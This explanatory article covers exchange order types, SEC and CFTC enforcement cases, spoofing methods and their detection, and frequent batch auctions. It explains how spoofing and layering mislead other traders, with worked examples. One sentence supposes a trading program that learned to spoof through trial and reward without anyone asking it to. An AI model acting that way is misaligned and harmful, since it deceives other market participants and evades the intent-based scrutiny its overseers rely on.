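| Once A's offer is gone | Moves to $10.01 with a new arrival time | Appears at $10.01 with its original arrival time |

Lena's order gets plain price sliding. A moment later, Milo sends B a Hide Not Slide order for the same number of shares at the same price. Then someone buys the last 100 shares on A, the best sell price rises to $10.02, and B may display orders at $10.01. Milo's order was already at $10.01, so it is first in line. Lena's order moves up from $10.00 and joins the queue behind his as if it had just arrived, although she sent it first. In Moallemi and Yuan's simulations, going from the back of a queue to the front was worth about $1 on 1,000 shares.

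Lena is also at a disadvantage while A's offer is still there. If someone sends B a market order to sell, Milo buys at $10.01 while Lena's order waits at $10.00. Hide Not Slide gets that seller a cent more than the displayed bid, but it does nothing for the seller on A, who displayed $10.01 first. Milo is willing to pay that price but waits on B for another seller, which is the behaviour the SEC wanted to discourage.

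### Post-only and sweep orders

Milo's order could still lose its rebate if it traded against a resting order on arrival. A post-only order prevents this because the exchange lets it trade only after it has rested in the book.

Intermarket sweep orders, by contrast, let an exchange fill an order without checking the other exchanges. If a fund wants to buy 5,000 shares that exchange A is offering at $10.03, while other exchanges show a few hundred shares at $10.01 and $10.02, the trade-through rule would normally stop A from filling the order until those cheaper shares were gone. The rule makes an exception if the fund marks its order as a sweep and simultaneously sends sweep orders to buy all the cheaper displayed shares. A can then fill the large order at once because, by marking the order, the fund has promised that the other orders are on their way.

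Exchanges' locked-market rules have a similar exception. A trader may display an order at a price that appears to lock the market if the trader also sends sweep orders to buy everything displayed at that price elsewhere.

A firm can combine the two features to get ahead of both Lena and Milo. Omar's program detects that only 100 shares are left on A at $10.01. It sends A a sweep order for those shares and sends B a post-only sweep order to buy 1,000 at $10.01. B displays the second order immediately, even if its own data still show A's offer. On EDGX, the larger of Direct Edge's two markets, an arriving sweep order that opened a new price went ahead of the Hide Not Slide orders waiting for that price, and those went ahead of the other repriced orders. Lena's order arrived first, then Milo's, then Omar's, but the queue at $10.01 is Omar, Milo, Lena.

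Omar pays a fee of about 30 cents on the 100 shares and gets a place at the front of the queue for 1,000. The method is too expensive when thousands of shares are still for sale at $10.01, because he would have to buy them all. It is legal if his program sends orders to every exchange that shows the price.

### Latour's missing orders

Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm owned by Tower Research, used sweep orders to hedge and to place post-only orders that would earn rebates. The SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015) reports that the firm sent more than a billion sweeps between October 2010 and April 2015. About 62 percent of them traded at least in part, compared with 7 percent of all its orders. About 12.6 million of the sweeps sent up to August 2014 did not meet the conditions for such orders.

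Most of the violations came from a programming error. Latour wasn't a member of three small exchanges, so it sent its orders for them to an exchange run by BATS, with an instruction to pass them on. In 2011 a programmer at Tower Research deleted code he thought was inefficient, which removed the instruction from the messages. BATS then filled the orders itself or cancelled them. The other exchanges kept accepting Latour's sweeps as though it had bought out the sellers on the small exchanges.

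The error lasted 15 months and affected about 9.3 million orders. Latour's checks missed it because they examined the orders before the faulty software translated them for the exchange. Latour found the error in October 2012, after the brokers' regulator FINRA asked about some of its trades, and fixed it within hours.

Most of the other violations happened because Latour's program mistook current prices for stale ones. When a sweep traded on an exchange and the displayed price there didn't change, the program treated the data as late and the displayed shares as gone. But sometimes the sweep had traded with a hidden order at a better price, and sometimes with the visible part of a larger order, which the exchange refilled at once. In both cases shares were still available at the displayed price, and Latour's next set of sweeps skipped them.

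The bad orders caused about 1.1 million trades at worse prices than another exchange displayed, and 1.7 million locked or crossed markets. The SEC said those harmed could include buyers whose earlier orders an exchange was hiding to avoid a lock, as in Lena's and Milo's case. It didn't estimate how many queue places Latour won this way, and it described errors and poor controls, not a plan to jump the queue. Robert Cohen of the SEC told reporters that other traders might otherwise have received those trades and rebates, according to Fox Business' *SEC Fines High-frequency Trading Firm Latour $8 Million* (2015).

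Latour made $2.78 million in profits and rebates from the bad orders, or about 22 cents an order. It repaid that sum with interest and paid a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, Jim Hamilton's blog (2015) reported.

### One process in the rulebook, three in use

Direct Edge's two markets, EDGA and EDGX, became registered exchanges in July 2010 and together handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015) traces Hide Not Slide to a customer's request. In late 2008, a high-frequency firm that the SEC calls Trading Firm A complained that price sliding made its orders lose their place in the queue. Sometimes an order that moved back up also traded immediately, so the firm paid a fee when it had expected a rebate.

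The firm asked for an order that would hide at the locking price and keep its original arrival time. It said that other markets already offered something similar, and that it would probably increase its orders to Direct Edge from 4 or 5 million a day to between 12 and 15 million. Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide in May 2009, announced it to all its customers by email, and left the notice on its website.

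Direct Edge then changed the design, which made the notice out of date. It planned a new hidden order that would trade only at the midpoint between the national best prices. It intended to place Hide Not Slide orders on EDGX at the midpoint too, but with lower priority than the new orders. It consulted Trading Firm A and another high-frequency firm, Trading Firm B, and both objected. Direct Edge kept the move to the midpoint but gave Hide Not Slide orders priority there. At Trading Firm B's suggestion, it also let post-only Hide Not Slide orders trade on arrival when the better price was worth more than the lost rebate.

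The rules that Direct Edge filed with the SEC described a single "displayed price sliding process." The two exchanges actually offered three:

- Single Re-Price moved an order by one tick and left it there.
- Price Adjust moved it by one tick, then moved it back with a new arrival time when the other exchange's price changed.
- Hide Not Slide hid the order at a better price and gave it priority over the other repriced orders when it came back into view.

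Direct Edge also changed which version a member got by default. In July 2010 the default was Hide Not Slide on both exchanges. In October it became Price Adjust on both, and in November EDGA went back to Hide Not Slide. Direct Edge noted internally that much of the business using the default came from important high-frequency firms, and that it could lose substantial revenue if they didn't adjust. It contacted the affected firms before the October change and reminded them to mark their orders Hide Not Slide. Direct Edge updated its public technical documents, but a member unfamiliar with Hide Not Slide ended up with Price Adjust, the inferior version, on EDGX.

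For a short time, post-only Hide Not Slide orders also broke time priority on EDGX. Suppose Rosa was already offering shares there at $10.01 when a post-only Hide Not Slide order to buy at $10.01 arrived. It couldn't trade with her because that would make it the taker, so EDGX let it rest, hidden, at $10.01. If Sam then offered shares at $10.01, he traded with the hidden buyer immediately, ahead of Rosa. Direct Edge changed the system on 2 September 2010 after members complained that later orders were jumping ahead of earlier ones.

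In January 2015 the two exchanges agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2015) called this its largest penalty ever against a national securities exchange. BATS had owned the exchanges since merging with Direct Edge a year earlier. The SEC also required the exchanges to record who asked for each new order type and why, and to give all members the same information.

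The SEC charged the exchanges with breaking their own rulebooks and failing to file accurate ones. It did not find that Hide Not Slide was unlawful. In late 2014 it had approved new rules that described Hide Not Slide and Price Adjust in full. Until then, Hide Not Slide was an exploit in the sense that the SEC had not agreed to this use of its rule. After the approval it is harder to call it an exploit, because the SEC knew how the order worked and allowed it.

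In July 2015 EDGX filed to replace Hide Not Slide with an instruction called Display-Price Sliding, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2015). Under its current Display-Price Sliding rule, BYX, a sister exchange, still ranks an order at the locking price while displaying it at a worse one.

### Haim Bodek and the exchanges' defence

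The best-known critic of Hide Not Slide was Haim Bodek, who had traded options at Goldman Sachs and UBS before starting his own firm, Trading Machines. The firm began losing money in 2009. Bodek said a Direct Edge employee told him at a party that December that he was using the wrong orders and should try Hide Not Slide. He took his complaint to the SEC in 2011, and The Wall Street Journal published an article about it in September 2012.

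Bodek's story doesn't prove that order types caused his firm's losses, since a trading strategy can fail for many reasons. The SEC doesn't identify whistleblowers, so its public documents don't show how much of the case came from him. Its findings do support his account that Hide Not Slide orders went ahead of ordinary ones and that Direct Edge gave some firms better explanations than others. However, a customer who read Direct Edge's notices could have learned the basic design from the 2009 email.

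Exchanges defend these order types as a way for members to comply with the locked-market rule, and the history partly supports this defense. Direct Edge developed price sliding after the SEC adopted the rule, and other markets did the same around that time. Oliver Sung of Cboe, which now owns EDGA and EDGX, made the same argument at an SEC roundtable, saying that exchanges currently need order types that hide and reprice orders that would otherwise lock the market.

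But plain price sliding complied with the rule too, so compliance can't explain why Hide Not Slide orders got a better place. A better argument for Hide Not Slide is that it ranks orders by the price their owners are willing to pay. Milo was willing to pay $10.01 the whole time, and price-time priority should reward that. Lena was equally willing and came first, so she would have been ahead of him if both had used Hide Not Slide and no sweep had arrived. She lost her place because she used a different order type, and the worst part of the Direct Edge case is that the exchange made that choice easier for some members to understand than for others.

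In *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*, the SEC's chair said that exchanges had filed clearer descriptions of their order types at her request. Critics of the SEC thought it had the wrong priorities. In *High Frequency Litigation*, Sokol (2016) favors rules that make markets compete, rather than aggressive enforcement against high-frequency traders.

### The 2026 proposal to drop both rules

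On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing both rules. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005.

One reason for the proposal is the number of order types. Matt Mackenzie of the trading firm Optiver told the SEC that his firm uses about 50 complex ones and has to develop strategies for them. Robinhood's letter cites an estimate of 2,000 variations across all exchanges. The SEC believes this complexity favours traders with the most data and computing power. According to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), the SEC is also concerned that a broker may have to buy 100 shares on one exchange before filling the rest of a large investor's order elsewhere, which can reveal what the investor is doing.

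The SEC also says that the trade-through rule has helped scatter orders across exchanges and feed the race for speed. It argues that markets now have fast connections to one another, and that without the rule brokers would still have a legal duty to seek the best terms for their customers.

The argument against the locked-market provision is that it can widen spreads. In a heavily traded stock with a one-cent spread, a market maker who earns a rebate on both sides might be willing to buy and sell at the same price. The provision forbids that quote, so investors pay the extra cent. A buyer might also want to bid $10.01 against a $10.01 offer because taking the offer would cost $10.013 with the fee.

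The SEC expects crossed markets to disappear quickly, because anyone can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. With a one-cent tick, the smallest cross is worth one cent a share, and the two taker fees total at most 0.6 cents. But if the SEC introduced the half-cent tick and left the cap on each fee at 0.3 cents, the smallest cross would be worth 0.5 cents and the fees could still total 0.6, so nobody would have a reason to clear it. Mehmet Kinak of the fund manager T. Rowe Price supported allowing locked markets but worried about crossed ones without a fee cap. Sung warned that rarely traded stocks might stay crossed all day.

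Whether investors would get worse prices is harder to settle. SEC staff compared regular trading hours with the early and late sessions, when the trade-through rule doesn't apply. In regular hours, 0.3 percent of trades in company stocks took place at worse prices than another exchange displayed, compared with 0.5 percent before the open and 0.4 percent after the close. These small differences suggest the rule does little, but some firms follow it even when they don't have to. Joe Mecane of Citadel Securities told the SEC that his firm does.

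The staff also looked at displayed orders too small for the rule to protect. In high-priced stocks, trades bypassed these orders 1 to 5 percent of the time on exchanges and 11 to 19 percent of the time off them. The rate fell as trades got larger, so the SEC expects standard-size orders to be bypassed less often. The off-exchange rate is still concerning, because most small investors' orders to trade immediately go to dealers off the exchanges.

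Cboe favours allowing locked markets, and the trading firm Jane Street says the trade-through rule now imposes costs on everyone. A trade group for firms that trade with their own money also blames the locked-market rule for complex order types. Its members are among the firms best equipped to use such orders, which suggests that maintaining the systems is now a heavy expense even for them.

Citadel Securities opposes repeal. Other critics fear that traders would display fewer orders, and individual investors have objected to losing a guarantee of the best price, according to FlexTrade's *SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate*. The headline of Basar (2026), *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*, indicates that opponents are also concerned about the quality of the national best bid and offer (NBBO). Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) questions the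 SEC's reasoning. Brokers connected to every exchange partly because the two rules required it, so today's good connections are weak evidence that the rules are unnecessary.

The comment period ended on 17 August 2026, and both rules are still in force, with a decision expected in early 2027.

### Which order types would lose their purpose

Sweep orders would lose their legal function if the SEC repealed both rules, because nobody would need an exception to them. The proposal would delete the definition of sweep orders from Regulation NMS. A trader could still send orders to several exchanges at once, but marking an order as a sweep would no longer make an exchange display an order that it would otherwise have to hide or reprice.

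Price sliding and its hidden variants would lose their purpose only if the exchanges also changed their own rules against locked markets, which the proposal doesn't require. The SEC expects most exchanges to do so, and Kevin Tyrrell of the NYSE said his exchange could retire many order types. If they do, Lena's order would appear at $10.01 as soon as it arrived, ahead of Milo's and Omar's. Firms would still race to be first in the queue, but they would start earlier, bidding $10.01 while others were still selling at that price.

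Post-only orders would survive repeal because traders use them mainly to secure the rebate. Repeal might even make them more awkward. Sidley asks whether a single exchange could display a locked market on its own book if both orders were post-only. The buy and sell orders would show the same price but could not trade with each other, because each could execute only as the maker.

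## How does spoofing work, and how does the law tell it from ordinary cancelling?

A spoofer displays orders that she means to cancel before anyone can trade with them. If she does this at several prices at once, traders call it layering. Spoofing is illegal, but a false order looks the same in the order book as an honest one, and honest traders cancel most of their orders too.

### Why false orders attract real ones

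Many trading programs use the resting orders in the book to forecast the next price change. A common measure compares the number of shares waiting at the best buy price, V_buy, with the number waiting at the best sell price, V_sell:

imbalance = (V_buy − V_sell) / (V_buy + V_sell).

The result is near 1 when buy orders dominate and near −1 when sell orders do. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang tested the measure on Nasdaq data from October 2017. They called a book buy-heavy if the imbalance was above one third and sell-heavy if it was below minus one third. Market orders to buy Intel's stock arrived about once every four seconds when the book was buy-heavy and once every 21 seconds when it was sell-heavy. The price also rose two and a half times as often. Traders who expect a rise don't want to wait in a queue, so they pay the best sell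 price immediately.

Suppose Vera wants to sell 500 shares of a stock. The book shows orders to buy 500 shares at $10.00, the best buy price, and to sell 500 at $10.01, the best sell price. If she sells at once, she gets $10.00 a share. Instead she offers her shares at $10.01, behind the 500 already there, and then places an order to buy 2,500 shares at $10.00. The book now shows 3,000 shares on the buy side and 1,000 on the sell side, an imbalance of 0.5. Programs that use such an imbalance to predict a price rise buy all 1,000 shares at $10.01, including hers. She then cancels the buy order, having made $5 more than by selling at once.

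Vera's large order can attract buyers only if some traders react to the book and its imbalance is a useful forecast. For Amazon, Google and Baidu, Cartea and colleagues found that market orders to buy arrived slightly more often when the book was sell-heavy, so a false buy order at the best price would probably have attracted nobody. Spoofing also depends on most other orders being genuine, because programs that kept losing money by trading on the imbalance would have no reason to keep using it.

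Vera's risk is that somebody sells 3,000 shares before she can cancel. She then buys 2,500 shares she didn't want, and the best buy price drops to $9.99. Selling them at that price loses her $25, as much as she makes from five successful spoofs, and she still has her original 500 shares to sell.

Cartea and colleagues modelled this trade-off for an investor with five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares in lots of 300. An honest investor sells 24 of the 30 lots with market orders. A spoofer who faces no fine sells only 15 lots that way and 24 with limit orders, which get better prices. She has to sell 39 lots in all because other traders fill nine lots of her false buy orders. On average she makes about $3,600 more than the honest investor, or 40 cents a share. That is surely too high. The other traders in the simulation never stop trusting the order book, so the price ends up 52 cents higher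 than it would have been, in a stock with a one-cent spread. The model is more useful for studying deterrence. The investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and stops entirely if it is large enough.

The model places the false orders at the best price. Real spoofers seldom do this, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025). A program with a large amount to sell could fill such an order at any moment. Spoofers usually place their orders deeper in the book, where programs that read several price levels can still see them but they can't be filled until the better-priced orders are gone.

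### The program that Sarao ordered

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from London as the only employee of his own company. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued him in April 2015. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) reproduces emails in which he described what he wanted his software to do.

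In June 2009 he asked his broker for help with a "cancel if close" function, which would cancel an order whenever the market came near its price. He then sent a longer list of requests to the company that made his off-the-shelf trading software. He wanted to enter several orders at different prices with one click. He also wanted an order to disappear as soon as anyone traded with a small part of it. If he was offering 500 contracts and somebody bought two, the software would cancel the other 498.

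The company made changes, and in November Sarao thanked it for a system that always kept his offers three, four, five and six price levels away from the best one. He asked for the code so that he could try new versions. The company had written the program to Sarao's instructions. A seller normally hopes the market will reach his price, but Sarao had asked for software that would withdraw the offer if it did.

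The program placed four to six large sell orders, each one tick apart, starting at least three or four ticks above the best sell price. Whenever the price moved, it moved all of them. The CFTC studied 12 days on which Sarao used it:

| | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size (contracts) | 504 | 7 |
| Average changes per order | 161 | Less than 1 |
| Share cancelled without trading | More than 99% | Less than 49%, for orders of similar size |

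The E-mini's order book showed only the total number of contracts at each of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices, so other traders couldn't tell that one person had placed the orders.

On 4 May 2010, for example, the best sell price was 1,172.50 when Sarao offered 600 E-mini contracts at each of the four prices from 1,173.25 to 1,174.00, worth more than $140 million in all. The program changed each order 152 times over the next 12 minutes, then cancelled them all before anyone had bought a contract. He turned the program on 31 times that day. While it was running, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After he turned it off, the price usually recovered within two or three minutes, so he bought contracts and sold them as it rose. He made $876,823 that day.

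He also placed orders for 2,000 contracts by hand, traded a smaller order on the opposite side and cancelled the large one, often within a second. Unlike high-frequency firms, which race to be first in line at a price, spoofers want to be last. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a "back-of-queue" program that exploited CME's matching rules to make his large orders less likely to trade.

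The CFTC alleged that he made about $6.4 million on the 12 days it studied, and about $40 million from E-mini trading between 2010 and 2015. The $40 million includes everything he made in that market, so it isn't an estimate of his profits from spoofing.

### Did he cause the flash crash?

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index, already down more than 300 points, fell another 600 between 1:42 and 1:47 p.m. Chicago time. It stopped falling after CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

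Sarao had started his layering program at 11:17 that morning with five sell orders, and he added a sixth at 1:13 p.m. The six orders totalled 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million. For more than two hours his orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the book. By the end they were almost as large as the buy side. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times, and he made $879,018 that day, according to the criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker reprinted.

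The government argued that these orders made the book lopsided, which helped drive buyers away, and that the lack of buyers helped cause the crash. The criminal complaint describes the imbalance as "a cause, among other factors." In the 2016 settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance.

There are several reasons to doubt that he mattered much:

- He cancelled the six orders at 1:40 p.m., and the steepest fall began a minute later. Removing sell orders should have helped the price.
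- The book would have been lopsided without him. If 3,600 contracts were 20 to 29 percent of the sell side and nearly equalled the buy side, other traders' sell orders still outnumbered buy orders by more than two to one.
- He used the same program on at least 442 days, and the market crashed on one of them.
- A much larger seller was active. The regulators' joint report in September 2010 focused on a mutual fund company's program that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 1:32 p.m. It was selling contracts that the fund really wanted to sell.

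Grundfest, Laughlin and Eric Aldrich later studied the order records from the day of the crash and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused it.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The E-mini fell 3.6 percent while the program was running, and buyers who left because of what they saw in the book wouldn't necessarily have returned as soon as he cancelled. He probably made a fragile market somewhat more fragile. His admission adds little, because he made it as part of a settlement and admitted only to contributing to the imbalance, a much weaker claim than causing the crash.

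British police arrested him in April 2015, and he pleaded guilty in Chicago on 9 November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). Prosecutors had charged him with 22 counts. In the CFTC's case, the court ordered him to give up $12.9 million, pay a penalty of $25.7 million and never trade in US futures markets again. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

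### A law about intent

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the price moved or that anybody lost money. The ban took effect in July 2011, after the flash crash, so the CFTC's case about that day rested on older rules against manipulating prices.

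Michael Coscia started spoofing the next month and later became the first person to stand trial for it. He had paid a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs that traded futures on CME and the Intercontinental Exchange. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) described one sequence in copper futures. Coscia placed an order to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next it placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large sell orders, totalling 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765. The small order filled, and the program cancelled the large ones.

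Coscia had sold five contracts and bought five back one tick lower in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated this tens of thousands of times in ten weeks and made $1.4 million. Much of that came from other automated traders. A witness from the trading firm Teza said it had lost $10,000 in an hour of trading with him.

Coscia's defence was that his orders were real. Anyone could have traded with them, and some people did. The jury had to decide what he had intended when he placed them, and most of the evidence came from the design of his programs and the records they left:

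- Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market.
- The programs cancelled large orders after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as anyone traded with part of one, or once the small order had filled.
- On CME, 35.61 percent of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones.
- Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

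When CFTC lawyers asked why his program protected the large orders from trading but not the small ones, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him on all counts in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### If everyone cancels, who is spoofing?

On appeal, Coscia argued that the law was too vague to enforce fairly. He said that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing concrete separated his intentions from theirs. The objection is reasonable, because a market maker knows when it places an order that it will almost certainly cancel it.

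The appeals court answered that expecting to cancel is different from intending to. An honest trader cancels because something happens after placing the order, such as a change in price, and would otherwise have traded. The court gave the example of a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange must either fill completely at once or cancel. These orders are usually cancelled, but the traders who place them want them to be filled. The judges found that Coscia always meant to cancel his large orders, and they upheld his conviction in August 2017.

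That distinction is hard to apply because any program that cancels orders does so under set conditions. Coscia's lawyers argued that the government was separating orders that a trader intends to fill in some circumstances from orders that he intends to cancel in some circumstances, descriptions that could fit the same order. Each of Coscia's three cancelling rules could also appear in an honest trader's program. For example, a market maker might well cancel the rest of an order after a partial fill, because the fill may mean that a better-informed trader has arrived.

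The rules are much harder to explain together. Coscia applied them only to large orders, which were always on the opposite side of the market from a small order he wanted to fill. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate, while Coscia had two sizes and two very different rates. Comparing orders of similar size also weakens the 98 percent argument. In Sarao's case, other traders cancelled fewer than half of their very large orders without trading. The high overall cancellation rate comes mostly from small quotes that market makers keep updating.

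The test therefore works when the program's design is this lopsided, or when the trader has explained it to somebody. It is less certain when a trader would accept a fill but hopes to avoid one. The second criminal trial for spoofing, in 2018, ended in an acquittal, according to *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement* (2019). If a program had learned to spoof by trial and reward, without anyone asking it to, prosecutors would also have no emails or programmer's testimony.

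### Is a false order a lie?

Prosecutors also charge spoofers with fraud. The main case concerns JPMorgan's precious metals desk. According to the Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing*, the scheme ran for more than eight years and involved thousands of trading sequences. Colleagues testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof and got angry when somebody traded against a false order before they could cancel it.

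Three of the traders, Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan, appealed their convictions. They argued that the people who traded with them bought or sold exactly the metal contracts they had agreed to, at the agreed price. They said a spoof order misled others only about supply and demand, as a negotiator does when he pretends to be less eager than he is.

The appeals court that had ruled against Coscia rejected this argument in August 2025. It held that placing an order tells the market that the trader intends to trade, while a spoofer secretly intends to cancel. A recent Supreme Court decision had also established that fraud doesn't require the victim to lose money. The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticised the ruling in *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. It is debatable whether a spoof order was a false statement, because the defendants would have had to honour it if another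 trader had accepted it.

That criticism has some force, since a spoof order is a binding offer for as long as it stays in the book. But Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the flash crash, and only 81 contracts traded. Those orders were binding only in a technical sense, because the program moved them away whenever the price came near.

### How common is it, and how much does it earn?

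Convictions can't show how often spoofing happens, because they cover only people regulators caught. To estimate its frequency, researchers need records that identify each trader, which exchanges rarely release.

The best-known study to use such records is by Lee and co-authors (2013), who had account-level data from the Korea Exchange. They counted an order as a spoof if it was at least six ticks from the market price and at least twice the size of the previous day's average order. According to Cartea and colleagues' summary, these orders made the book look lopsided, moved the price and very rarely traded, and the people who placed them made substantial extra profits. Spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced stocks of small companies whose managers disclosed little. A 2015 study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange by Wang also found that spoofing was profitable, and that it increased volatility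 and widened spreads. It found more spoofing where prices and trading volume were high, so the two studies differ on which markets attract it.

The Korean definition doesn't measure intent, so it would include someone who places a large, low bid in the hope of a bargain. It would also miss most of Sarao's layered orders, which usually began only three or four ticks away, and the large orders that Coscia placed within a tick or two of his small ones. The study is good evidence that large, distant orders can move prices profitably, but a count of spoofing based on its definition could be too high or too low.

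Newer detection methods face the same difficulty. Programs trained on prosecuted cases will look for spoofers who resemble those already caught, while programs that search for unusual behaviour will also flag unusual trading that isn't spoofing. Fabre and Challet avoided both problems by calculating what a spoofer would have gained. They trained a neural network on orders for bitcoin and ether at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order, given the order's size and its distance from the market. They then calculated whether a trader with a genuine order on the other side could have expected to profit from the movement.

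The study found that 31 percent of large orders over four days could have spoofed the market. Honest large orders move the price too, so these weren't necessarily spoofs. An exchange can use the method to identify, in real time, which orders deserve a closer look. Determining whether the person who placed an order meant to trade still requires other evidence, such as what that person was doing on the opposite side of the book.

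### Recent cases

Most of the spoofers US authorities pursued in 2025 and 2026 were individuals trading through ordinary brokers. The most detailed case is against Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader who had founded a small hedge fund. According to the SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), he manipulated more than 150 American depositary receipts, US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. He chose ones that hardly traded, because one small order could change their national best price.

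On 23 January 2023, the best sell price for the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor was $7.38. Wang offered to sell 100 shares at $7.33, the new best price, and cancelled the order four seconds later. He repeated this at lower and lower prices until the best offer was about $7.05. Then he bought 4,400 shares through a different broker, mostly or entirely in his wife's name, for about $6.87 each, the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices. The next morning he pushed the best buy price up from $6.65 to as much as $7.00 and sold all the shares at $7.15 or more. He made about $1,270, and his orders accounted for all the trading in the security on both days.

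Vera's trick works only if other traders treat an imbalance as a forecast. Wang's worked because somebody was willing to trade at the midpoint of the national best prices, and he could set one of those prices with an order worth about $700. The SEC had described a very similar trick against a dealer in 2010.

Prosecutors had unusually clear evidence of his intent. His computer contained notes saying that the "most important thing is to hide," that hiding "requires having some losses," and that if anyone asked, he didn't know about "layering or spoofing or those things." According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million, roughly $430 for each of more than 3,000 instances over three years.

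In August 2026 the SEC (2026) settled with Frank Cerisano of Las Vegas, who had allegedly made $1.1 million in four years with the same method of spoofing through one broker and trading through another. One broker warned him and then closed his account, so he moved to others. Neither broker in such a scheme sees both the spoof orders and the trades that profit from them, which helps explain how it could last for years.

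These settlements also show the size of the fines, which determines whether spoofing is profitable in Cartea and colleagues' model. If a spoofer who gets caught must pay a fixed total, spoofing loses money on average only when the chance of getting caught exceeds the gains divided by that total. The table applies this to Sarao, Cerisano and an options trader who settled in August 2025, as reported in *Calif. Trader To Pay SEC $358K Over Spoofing Allegations* (Ruscoe, 2025).

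| | Gains from spoofing | Total payment | Spoofing loses money if the chance of getting caught is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao | $12.9 million | $38.6 million | 33% |
| Options trader | $234,000 | $358,000 | 65% |
| Cerisano | $1.12 million | $1.48 million | 76% |

The two recent settlements would deter a spoofer who cared purely about money only if he believed that regulators catch most offenders. This calculation leaves out legal costs, trading restrictions and prison, which is probably the strongest deterrent. Wang seems to have left out prison too, since he guessed in his notes that the worst outcome was a financial penalty and that any charges would most likely be civil. The crime he admitted carries up to five years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 30 September 2026.

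## Would trading in frequent batches remove these strategies?

Prosecutors catch spoofers one at a time, and racing to trade on public news is legal, so penalties can't end most of these strategies. Budish and colleagues proposed changing the matching rule instead. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price.

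### One auction by hand

The exchange repeats the same steps all day:

1. During the interval, traders send, change and cancel orders, which only the exchange can see.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers would take at each price and how many sellers would supply.
3. It finds the price at which the two totals balance, called the clearing price. If the highest buy price is below the lowest sell price, nothing trades.
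4. It fills every buy order above the clearing price and every sell order below it, all at the clearing price.
5. If one side has too many shares at exactly the clearing price, orders from earlier intervals go first. Orders from the latest interval share what remains in proportion to their size.
6. It publishes the price, the number of shares traded, and the total demand and supply at each price. Unfilled orders stay for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

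Suppose an interval ends with Nina bidding for 300 shares at $10.03 and Paul for 200 at $10.02. At $10.01, Tess bids for 100 shares, Uma for 300 and Will for 100. Tess's order has been waiting since an earlier auction. Sellers offer 200 shares at $10.00, 500 at $10.01 and 400 at $10.02.

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
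| $10.03 | 300 | 1,100 | 300 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 1,100 | 500 |
| $10.01 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| $10.00 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The clearing price is $10.01, and 700 shares trade. Nina and Paul together get the 500 shares they ordered and pay less than they bid. That leaves 200 shares for the three people who bid exactly $10.01. Tess gets her 100, and Uma and Will share the other 100 in proportion to their orders, so Uma gets 75 and Will gets 25. Afterwards the best buy price is $10.01 and the best sell price is $10.02, as in an ordinary order book.

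Sometimes demand and supply balance over a range of prices. If Tess, Uma and Will had not taken part and sellers had offered only 300 shares at $10.01, 500 shares could have traded at any price from $10.01 to $10.02. The original proposal sets the price at the midpoint, and *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) notes that several cryptocurrency trading systems do too.

Many intervals would pass without a trade, and the waiting orders would carry over to the next one. On a few days sampled in 2011, there were no trades in 14 percent of seconds for SPY, 38 percent for JPMorgan's stock and 73 percent for Google's.

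### Why sniping stops paying

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when public news raises their value to $10.03. In a batch auction, it can cancel the offer at any time before the interval ends. If the news comes halfway through a 100-millisecond interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to react, while the winners of London's races most often won by 5 to 10 microseconds.

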